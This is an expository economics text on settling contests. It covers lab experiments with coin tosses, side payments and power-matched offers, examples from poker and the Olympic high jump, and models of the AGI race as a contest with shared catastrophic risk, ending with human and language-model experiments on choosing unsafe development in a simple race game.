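If two rivals can enforce an agreement, they should settle whenever a contest would waste part of the prize. Economists have tested this by giving students in laboratory contests a chance to settle before they spend anything. Most of the students spend more than theory predicts when they compete, so they have even more to gain from settling. Even so, in most of these experiments about a third or more of the pairs competed when they could have made an enforceable deal.

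### A binding coin toss

Kimbrough and colleagues tested their prediction that rivals will agree to a fair coin toss only if neither is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the other. They had 180 students compete in pairs for 100 francs, worth $4, under Tullock's formula with r = 1. One student's spending counted 1.5 times as much as the partner's in half the sessions and four times as much in the other half. Each student kept the same partner for 15 rounds, then switched roles and played 15 more with a new partner. The experimenters paid students for four randomly chosen rounds.

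Half of the sessions of each kind offered a coin toss at the start of every round. If both students agreed, the computer tossed the coin and gave the winner the prize; otherwise they had to compete. The toss is worth an expected 50 to each student. The stronger student expects 36 from competing when 1.5 times as strong as the rival and 64 when four times as strong, so every pair should accept the toss in the first case and compete in the second.

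| Strength ratio | Predicted contests | Actual contests | Stronger student refused the toss | Weaker student refused the toss | Pair kept, without a toss | Pair kept, with a toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 40% | 33% | 13% | 44.9 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 100% | 63% | 60% | 6% | 54.8 | 76.1 |

Unequal pairs competed more often, as predicted, but the difference was much smaller than the theory implies. The last two columns show how much of the prize a pair had left, on average, after paying for its effort. The toss helped both kinds of pair, although in theory it should have made no difference to the very unequal ones.

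Mistakes explain this pattern better than a dislike of unequal outcomes or spite, because any mistake raises a predicted rate of 0 percent and lowers a predicted rate of 100 percent. A dislike of unequal outcomes would make stronger students accept the toss too often at both ratios, and spite would make them refuse it too often at both. Mistakes also cost the stronger student only 14 francs at either ratio, or about 7 cents a round, since the experimenters paid only four rounds in 30. With practice, the students who were four times as strong refused the toss more often.

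### Paying the rival to withdraw

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, studied a different deal, in which one student could offer the other money to stay out of the contest. The 104 students were equally strong, competed for 60 francs ($2), and met a new partner in each of 30 rounds. In some sessions, accepting the money barred the recipient from competing, while in others the recipient could take it and compete anyway.

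Each student could expect to gain 15 from competing. With enforcement, the first student should therefore offer 15 and the second should accept, leaving the first with 45. Without enforcement, nobody should offer anything, because the recipient would gain by taking the money and competing anyway.

| | No offers allowed | Enforced offers | Unenforced offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | none | 26.2 | 11.0 |
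| Contests avoided | 0% | 68% | 14% |
| Average effort of those who competed | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Average gain of the student who could offer | 0.7 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| Average gain of the other student | 0.7 | 20.1 | 14.0 |

Without offers, the students used up almost the whole prize competing for it. Enforced offers saved most of the prize. These offers were much closer to an equal split than predicted, but recipients still refused 32.5 percent of them. The refused offers averaged 23.3, while students who competed after refusing gained only about 3.5 on average.

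One explanation comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often refuse offers they consider unfair. Here chance decided which student could make the offer, so the recipient may have seen no reason for that student to keep more. Some students may also have enjoyed competing. Students who refused more offers also tended to offer less when it was their turn.

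Students made an unenforced offer in 68.5 percent of rounds, although the theory predicts none. When the offer was 40 or more, recipients stayed out of the contest 46 percent of the time, even though they could not predict when they might meet the same partner again. Most of the saving came from milder competition rather than avoided contests. Recipients also turned down 43 of the 370 positive offers, although they could have kept the money and still competed. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some did not want to take money under false pretences, and that others wanted to show that a larger offer would have kept them out.

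In a later experiment with unenforced offers, Kimbrough and Sheremeta's *Why can't we be friends?* (2014) gave the right to make offers to the students who did best in a general-knowledge quiz. These pairs were 44 percent more likely to avoid a contest than pairs whose roles were assigned by chance, mainly because students who had earned their position offered more. But when the recipient competed anyway, these students retaliated by spending more, which cancelled the benefit. A sense of entitlement can therefore make a deal more likely but also increase spending when the deal fails.

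### A coin toss the loser can ignore

Powell's objection to settling wars by lottery was that the loser would fight anyway. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, recreated this problem with 198 students, who competed for 100 francs, worth $1, and kept the same partner for all 30 rounds. After seeing the result of a coin toss, either student could reject it and force a contest on equal terms with r = 1. A loser who cares only about the money at stake in that round will always reject the result.

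In one version, the computer tossed the coin in every round. In another, it did so only if both students asked. In a third, both had to ask and each then paid 5 francs. The table covers rounds 5 to 29, leaving out the unsettled early rounds and the last one.

| | Automatic toss | Toss on request, free | Toss on request, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Loser accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
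| Contests avoided, out of all rounds | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average effort of those who competed | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |

Losers accepted most of the unenforced results, probably in large part because refusing could have ended the pair's cooperation in later rounds. In theory, a known final round should undo such cooperation, as a fixed last instalment can undo a deal made in small steps, but the students cooperated until near the end. In another experiment, strangers who exchanged unenforced payments avoided far fewer contests, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

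Students who had paid for the toss were the most likely to accept a loss. Kimbrough and colleagues favour the explanation that paying signals a willingness to cooperate, and that people who do not intend to accept a loss are less likely to pay. They also consider whether students accepted the result to avoid wasting the fee, which the experiment cannot rule out. The results give little support to a third explanation, that people respect a procedure more if they have chosen it, because the free toss on request did not do significantly better than the automatic one.

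The fee alone is too small to deter cheats. A student who always accepts a win and rejects a loss can expect 57.5 from one round with an honest partner, after paying the fee, compared with 45 for an honest student. The honest partner is protected because the first loss exposes the cheat, and the partner can then stop asking for the toss. The signal may therefore work less well between rivals who will meet only once.

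The fee also reduced the number of settlements, because few pairs chose to pay it. Five of the pairs that never tossed the coin still kept more than 90 of the 100 francs in an average round, which is more than they could have kept by paying for the toss every time. They seem to have reached an unspoken understanding to spend little, as rivals in a repeated contest sometimes can.

### Shifting power and private information

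*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) tests separately how the commitment problem and private information about the cost of war affect conflict. Players in its experiments bargained while the balance of power was about to change. The commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict, but private information made no significant difference. The study uses Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War to check whether this is realistic.

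Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) obtained similar results in a game with two stages. In each stage, a rising power makes an offer and a declining power accepts it or fights. The declining power is less likely to win a fight in the second stage. Declining powers started fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit to its later offer, which is consistent with Powell's condition for war. Communication and repeated play also reduced wars. When fighting was very costly and the first offer was large enough, wars almost disappeared.

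Both studies seem to conflict with the finding that students accepted the result of a coin toss that nobody enforced. But those students risked little by trusting their partners, because losing a toss did not weaken them in the next round, whereas waiting weakens a declining power.

### Offers that match the balance of power

The coin toss gives strong and weak players the same chance, which may be why unequal pairs refused it more often. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let the deal vary with strength. Their 288 students in Munich competed for 549 points, worth about €11, and met a new partner in each of 30 rounds. Effort cost one student in each pair less than the other. In equilibrium, the stronger student would win 56 percent of the time in nearly equal pairs and 78 percent of the time in unequal ones.

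For half of the students, the computer proposed a split at these odds, which was 305 to 244 in nearly equal pairs and 427 to 122 in unequal ones. Either student could reject it. The other students each named a demand without knowing their partner's. If the two demands totaled at most 549, both students received what they had asked for. Otherwise, they competed.

| How the students could settle | Contests between nearly equal students | Contests between unequal students |
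|---|---|---|
| Computer proposed a split at the odds of winning | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Each student named a demand | 26.9% | 53.2% |

When the proposed split matched each side's odds of winning, unequal strength made no significant difference to how often the two sides fought. This supports the political scientist Donald Wittman's argument that the balance of power should affect the terms of peace but not the chance of war, because the stronger side demands more and the weaker side settles for less.

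When the students had to name their own demands, inequality doubled the frequency of contests. Nearly equal students had an obvious number to choose, half the prize, which made up 67 percent of their demands, but unequal students had no such number. When unequal students reached a deal, the stronger student received an average of 312 points, slightly less than the 319 that stronger students earned by competing. The weaker student received 178, compared with about 3 from competing, so all of the gain from settling went to the weaker side. In further sessions, the computer suggested a split but left the students free to name other demands. Unequal students still competed 51 percent of the time, so the lack of an obvious split did not fully explain their contests.

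Weaker students rejected about 30 percent of the computer's proposals, and stronger students about 9 percent. When the computer proposed an equal split to nearly equal pairs, contests remained about as frequent. Weaker students rejected only 8 percent of these equal splits, but stronger students rejected 35 percent.

Only some of these refusals make financial sense. When unequal students received the proposal meant for nearly equal ones, the stronger student was offered 305, less than the threat point of 332, and rejected it 45 percent of the time. When nearly equal students received the proposal meant for unequal ones, the weaker student was offered 122, more than the threat point of 108, but rejected it 62 percent of the time.

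*Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) offers one reason for refusing a split that pays more than fighting. In its model, a way of behaving spreads if those who follow it do better than others, so in a small population it can pay to harm a rival. A player who would win a fight with probability p accepts a share of the prize only if it is at least

p × (1 + (n − 2) × p) / (n − 1)

where n is the size of the population. When n is very large, this comes to p², the ordinary threat point in a Tullock contest with r = 1. When n is 2, it comes to p. Two equal players would then each insist on half of the prize, although either could expect only a quarter of it from an ordinary contest.

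This theory cannot fully explain the results from Munich. The computer's original proposals gave each student a share of exactly p, which students should accept under the theory even when n is 2. Herbst and colleagues suggest that weaker students also cared about finishing ahead of their partner, which they could do only by competing.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) found that a balance of power helped keep the peace in an experiment on arms races. Trade that benefited both sides made attacks less likely but did not necessarily stop the players from arming. Together with the coin toss and the students' own demands, these results suggest that equal strength helps most when rivals cannot easily adjust a deal to their strength.

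### Small prizes and short memories

Students in these experiments competed for between $1 and about €11 a round, so turning down an unfair offer or enjoying a fight cost them little. Rivals for a prize worth millions would give up much more money for the same satisfaction, so they might refuse less often. But they might also fight harder over their reputation, and these experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

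The students also acted for themselves, whereas the head of a company or a government must justify a deal to shareholders, voters or generals, some of whom may gain from a contest even if the organisation as a whole loses. Professional negotiators may make fewer mistakes than students, but they may be better at bluffing.

When deals were enforceable, the computer enforced them at no cost and without error. Nobody could prepare for the contest in secret during the talks, and a student who had given up the prize could not reverse that decision. When deals were not enforceable, a betrayed student lost at most a few dollars and started the next round on equal terms. None of the coin-toss or side-payment experiments let the winner use the prize to become stronger in later rounds, which is when promises to share are hardest to keep.

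### Deals with larger stakes

Rivals sometimes settle over much larger prizes. Kimbrough and colleagues mention that the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell $17.8 million worth of art. The collection's owner had asked them to, so the example shows that large firms will accept the result of a random draw, but not that they will choose one unprompted.

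A drug company whose patent is nearing its end may make a side payment to a maker of generic drugs to delay a cheaper version. According to Kimbrough and Sheremeta, the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that these deals delayed generics by 17 months on average and cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. The companies avoid a costly contest that would have benefited patients.

Poker players often settle near the end of a tournament. Each player pays the same entry fee for a stack of chips and drops out after losing them all, and the last to survive win the largest prizes. The players still in may agree to divide the remaining prize money. A common way to value each stack for this purpose is the Independent Chip Model, which assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals that player's share of all the chips. To find the chance of finishing second, it removes the winner's chips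 and applies the same rule to the rest.

Suppose three players remain and the prizes are 50, 30 and 20. The table compares this model with a simpler method, which gives each player the lowest prize of 20 and divides the remaining 40 in proportion to chips.

| Player's share of the chips | Independent Chip Model | Lowest prize plus a share by chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.39 | 40 |
| 30% | 32.75 | 32 |
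| 20% | 28.86 | 28 |

The simpler method favours the leader. A leader with 90 percent of the chips would get 56 under that method, more than the first prize of 50, but about 48 under the Independent Chip Model.

Tournament deals are armed settlements, since the players have already paid the entry fee and played for hours. A deal therefore saves little effort. Its main benefit is removing risk, so risk-neutral players with no edge in skill would gain almost nothing from it. The model also leaves out skill, so a strong player may hold out for more than the formula gives, just as a stronger rival refuses a fair coin toss.

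At the Triton Million poker tournament in London in 2019, the last two players, Bryn Kenney and Aaron Zang, were competing for a first prize of £19 million and a second prize of £11.67 million. Kenney had more chips, and they agreed that he would get about £16.9 million and Zang about £13.8 million. Zang then won the tournament but received less money than Kenney. The players did not have to trust each other to pay, because the organisers held the prize money.

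Organisers object when a deal affects who wins. At the 2025 World Series of Poker, one of the last two players in an event stood to collect an extra $1 million from another company for winning. Rivals have the most to gain from a side payment when one of them values winning more than the other does. Observers alleged that the two players had colluded, and after an investigation the organisers recognised no winner and divided the remaining prize money equally between the players.

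Sport depends on spectators believing that the players are trying to win. Tennis's anti-corruption rules forbid players to accept money for giving less than their best effort, so paying a rival to withdraw would be a serious offence. In the 1970s, the American network CBS advertised a series of tennis matches as winner-take-all, although the players were guaranteed payments whatever the result. The broadcasting regulator found that CBS had misled the public.

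High jumpers who tie for first can share the title if they decide to stop jumping. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, Mutaz Barshim of Qatar and Gianmarco Tamberi of Italy both cleared 2.37 metres, failed three times at 2.39 and had identical records. When an official began to explain the jump-off that would separate them, Barshim asked whether they could have two golds. Both became Olympic champions, and nobody received silver. They did not have to divide a single prize, because the organisers could award a second gold medal.

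Hamish Kerr of New Zealand and Shelby McEwen of the United States faced the same choice in Paris in 2024 and competed in a jump-off, which Kerr won. If an outright gold is worth 100 to a jumper and a silver 50, a jump-off at even odds is worth 75, so both would prefer it only if they valued a shared gold at less than 75. Confidence could also explain the choice, but a jumper who valued a shared gold at 90 would need to believe his chance of winning was above 80 percent.

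## The race for a decisive AI advantage as a contest

Companies and governments are competing to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect the competition to end when one competitor builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above the human level. That developer might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. The race resembles a contest for a licence, except that the winner's system might cause a catastrophe that destroys the prize for everyone.

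### Does the winner take everything?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets the value of coming second in the race to AGI at about zero. Tan expects AGI to do mental work at almost no extra cost and to design better versions of itself, so its first owner would pull ahead in everything from scientific research to weapons. In Tan's view, a country that came second would lose both its markets and its independence.

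In late 2026, no developer has a decisive lead. Several companies offer models of similar strength, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind.

A gap of a few months could still become decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of this progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, so a lab that is three months ahead would finish while its rival was only halfway. The scenario assumes that research becomes ten times as productive along the way, so it shows how a small lead could become decisive but is not evidence that it will. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may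 overestimate what the winner would gain.

Labs may race hard even if the leader often fails to win the prize. In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning depends on how many months before its rivals it arrives. This is Hirshleifer's difference formula with arrival dates in place of effort. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab with two equally advanced rivals wins 39 percent of the time if it is three months ahead, 55 percent if it is a year ahead and 88 percent if it is three years ahead. These odds are far from winner-take-all, but they are enough to keep the three labs in the model racing at full speed.

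A race for market shares, like other contests in which the prize is divided, can be as fierce as a race for the whole prize. Whether the advantage is decisive matters more after the race, because a company or country that the winner dominates cannot punish the winner for breaking a deal.

### What the rivals spend

A lab that loses an AI race still has its data centres, unlike a firm that has lost a lobbying contest. Gan lists three uses for a lab's computing capacity: serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. All three run on the same chips, so a lab that stopped racing could use its capacity for customers or safety research instead. In Gan's scenario, racing labs put 50 percent of their capacity into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research.

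Some of the effort is still wasted. Labs that keep their findings private repeat each other's work, like the companies in Tullock's patent story, and they may build capacity that would not have been worth its cost without the race. But customers use the resulting models, so counting all AI investment as waste would overstate the loss.

Recent models of AI races mostly leave money out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that development has no direct cost, but that the faster the rivals go, the more likely they are to cause a catastrophe that ends everyone's profits. Suppose that two firms race for a prize of 100, that each has an even chance of winning, and that racing brings a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Each firm can expect 25, the same as each of the two firms that spent 25 lobbying for a licence. On average, the race destroys half the value of the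 prize, even though neither firm spends any money.

This line of work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled developers who decide once how much safety to give up for speed. The value of arriving first gives them less reason to be careful. Later models vary the number of rivals and let them watch and respond to each other.

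### More firms, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays its arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk that AGI will end in doom.

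In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

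Suppose, in a simplified example, that three firms compete for a prize of 100, that a catastrophe would cost each firm 60, and that the winner's AGI causes one with a probability of 70 percent. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 to the winner, so even the winner would prefer that nobody built it. A firm that stays out while the other two race expects to lose 0.7 × 60 = 42. If it joins, it has a one-in-three chance of the prize, worth 10 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 32. Joining is therefore better unless the firm's entry raises the probability of catastrophe above about 81 percent.

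More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. When there are only a few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Policies that restrict computing power can therefore increase the risk when there are few competitors.

According to the school's account, a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development should cause its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan's model implies that competitors would slow down less than this account suggests.

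### When shared ruin does not deter

Tan argues that even a large danger does not stop a race to deploy AGI, because a player faces the same danger whether it deploys AGI itself or lets its rival do so.

In a simplified version of the argument, deploying first has value V and cost I. The first deployment ends in ruin with probability q, in which case each player loses D. If there is no ruin, coming second has value S.

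expected gain from deploying first = (1 − q) × V − q × D − I

expected gain from coming second = (1 − q) × S − q × D

advantage of deploying first = (1 − q) × (V − S) − I

The loss from ruin, D, doesn't affect whether a player prefers to deploy first or come second. Suppose that V is 100, S is 0, I is 20, q is one half and D is 1,000. Deploying first has an expected value of −470 and coming second −500, so each player prefers to deploy first. If D were 10,000, deploying first would still be better by 30.

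Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players rush to deploy at an expected loss. In the example, with D at 1,000, a player wants to go first whenever V is above 40, but deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above 1,040. If D doubles to 2,000, the second threshold rises to 2,040 and the first stays at 40, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. In Tan's full model, the value of AGI also fluctuates and the players choose when to deploy.

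The argument assumes that a player who waits will see its rival deploy. If the rival would also wait, waiting would avoid the ruin, and a larger D would again be a reason to hold back. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way. By Tan's account, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon describes the choice before a race begins, and in that model mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

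The cost of ruin, D, also cancels out only if both players are equally likely to cause it. If a player believes its own AGI has a 40 percent chance of ending in ruin and its rival's has a 60 percent chance, the advantage of going first is 40 + 0.2 × D, with the same V, S and I as before. A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival therefore has more reason to race the worse ruin would be.

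Sharing the prize removes the incentive to rush. If the winner had to give the loser 30 of the 100 in the original example, going first would be no better than coming second. Tan also finds that a large enough private liability for unsafe deployment would eliminate the suicide region.

### Whether rivals notice and trust a stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can influence each other. Each firm advances at the same fixed speed until it decides to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using it, so if both firms stop, they can keep earning profits safely.

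Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue alone only while the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs. When the hazard is higher than this growth rate, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will stop too, so both stop.

The firms still go too far for their own good. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 percent, and the hazard of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, after about 2.3 years, and the chance of disaster by then is 53 percent. If they could make a binding agreement, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.25, the rate at which profits grow if both advance together. That would take about seven months,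 with a 12 percent chance of disaster.

Firms that learn of a stop only after a delay can do much worse. The next table gives the value of each course of action in years of current profit. It uses a more dangerous technology from the July paper, with a constant hazard of 1 a year, and a discount rate of 10 percent. Each firm gets 10 if both stop immediately and 1.2 if they race until disaster strikes.

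| Average time until a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Value of stopping first | Value of racing on until it notices that its rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 20 years | 1.1 | 2.3 |

If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, stopping first is worth less than racing, so both firms may race until disaster strikes. With faster detection, stopping first is better than an endless race, but each firm would rather stop second, so both may hold out for a while. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

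Trust matters as well. Suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that will never stop. With the same technology and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once or race until disaster |
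| Above 17% | Two willing firms probably stop |

At a chance of 50 percent, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. The thresholds are low because a firm has a lot to lose. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, stopping first would require a chance of about 38 percent.

Moderately fast detection can be worse than slow detection. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes three years, the two can stop together. If it takes one year, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm loses little by racing on while it checks whether the other has really stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile, and the firms can avoid disaster again.

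In the July model, a firm that stops can never start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in September, firms can pause and resume, while safety research advances at a steady speed. A disaster can occur only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Two firms whose AI is level with safety research can race ahead of it or keep pace with it.

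Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 40 percent, and the discount rate is 15 percent. The hazard is constant while the leader is ahead of safety research. The firms may also keep new models internal, so that rivals see them only after a delay. The table gives values in years of current profit.

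| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of keeping pace | Equilibrium if firms see everything | Longest delay at which firms can keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.1 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or keeping pace | 6 months |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or keeping pace | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 2.9 | 10 | Keeping pace | No limit |

When the hazard is below 5 percent, both firms gain more from racing than they lose to the danger. Above 25 percent, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, the firms can avoid racing if each threatens to race forever once the other starts, a strategy known in repeated contests as a grim trigger. The longer a firm takes to respond to its rival, the weaker this threat is, because the rival can build a larger lead in the meantime. With any delay, racing also remains an equilibrium, however dangerous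 it is.

Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in this model but changes nothing in Tan's. The models differ in whether a player that holds back can expect its rival to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. If they meant it, their companies face a coordination problem, and Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement to solve it.

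### How much of the speed the contest explains

Gan tries to measure how much competition speeds up the labs. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower takeoff is usually safer. Each lab decides what share of its computing capacity to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have.

Two forces push labs to go faster than is best for them as a group. Each lab considers the danger its speed creates for itself but ignores the danger it creates for the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each lab also improves its own chance of winning the prize by arriving earlier, although the group gains nothing from this.

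Gan expresses these forces as a hurdle, the reduction in total hazard that would persuade a lab to accept another month of delay. For N labs, the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to lose. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab has a hurdle of only 0.25 percent, because it counts all of the hazard, and no lab can use the rule to get ahead.

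The table shows the results for three labs. The last column is the labs' combined expected value, after discounting, if everything they stand to lose is worth 100.

| Case | Capacity put into research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 24 |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% | 61 |
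| Racing without the contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 77 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 79 |

Gan assumes that capacity doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a share of 0.06 percent is not a complete halt. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of a lab's capacity is more than one and a half times all the capacity it started with.

The share of the danger that the contest explains depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first, because each force multiplies the effect of the other. Racing raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of these points, or 91 percent. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability from 75 to 33 percent, which leaves 27 of the 69 points, or 39 percent, for the contest. The two shares average 65 percent.

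Gan took the assumed 18 months and 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based both figures on judgment. Gan also assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize, the growth in capacity and the 5 percent that labs spend on safety. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their capacity into research, and set κ at the value that would make three labs choose that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other forces cannot explain. The 69 months and the division of the gap follow from these inputs, and nobody has measured κ in the market.

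The contest matters less if the danger is smaller. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, removing it second closes 20 percent, and the average is 44 percent. No value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed if that probability is below about 12 percent or if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although Gan points out that the probability should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than when no speed is assumed.

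The number of labs and the value of a lead also change the outcome.

| Case | Capacity put into research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, a lead counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, a lead counts twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

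These results agree with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors make the race more dangerous, although in Gan's model each new lab brings its own computing capacity instead of sharing a fixed pool. The size of a decisive advantage also matters, even if the race does not depend on it, because halving the value of a lead cuts the probability of catastrophe by about a third.

A lab that slows down alone achieves little. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's share of 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three followed the rule. If a lab slows only slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is.

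Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect while labs keep racing. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its capacity into safety, racing labs raise their research share to 75 percent, the most they can, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With a common rule on research, the same safety share would lower it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

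In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would bring the danger closer for all of them. Real releases are late and incomplete, so today's open-weight models have only part of this effect. They also help foreign rivals, which the contest model does not include.

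### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race online. The analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

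Only the winner risked losing all earnings for unsafe choices. The probability of this loss was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

A single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe, much as a token effort wins Tullock's contest against a rival that makes none. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose safe development earn 59 points each. If one of them makes one unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and expects about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

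The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. When the two were level and the participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe choice by the opponent as after a safe one.

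The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The effect also depended on what the participant had done in the previous round. Because an unsafe choice could harm only the player who made it, the experiment does not test how people behave when one player's recklessness can ruin everyone.

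In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development in the first five rounds, compared with the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
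| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Each language model tended to play in its own narrow way, while the human participants ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. A model whose average is close to the human one, such as GPT-5.4-nano, may still respond to its opponent differently than humans do. The opponent's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, whereas the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do.

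In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often as it fell behind, from 20 percent of rounds when it was leading to 33 percent when it was last. But when the prompt placed the company's executive at the high end of a risk-taking scale, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

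Language models may also misunderstand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. They did not run this test on the other models, so some of those models' choices may also reflect such errors.

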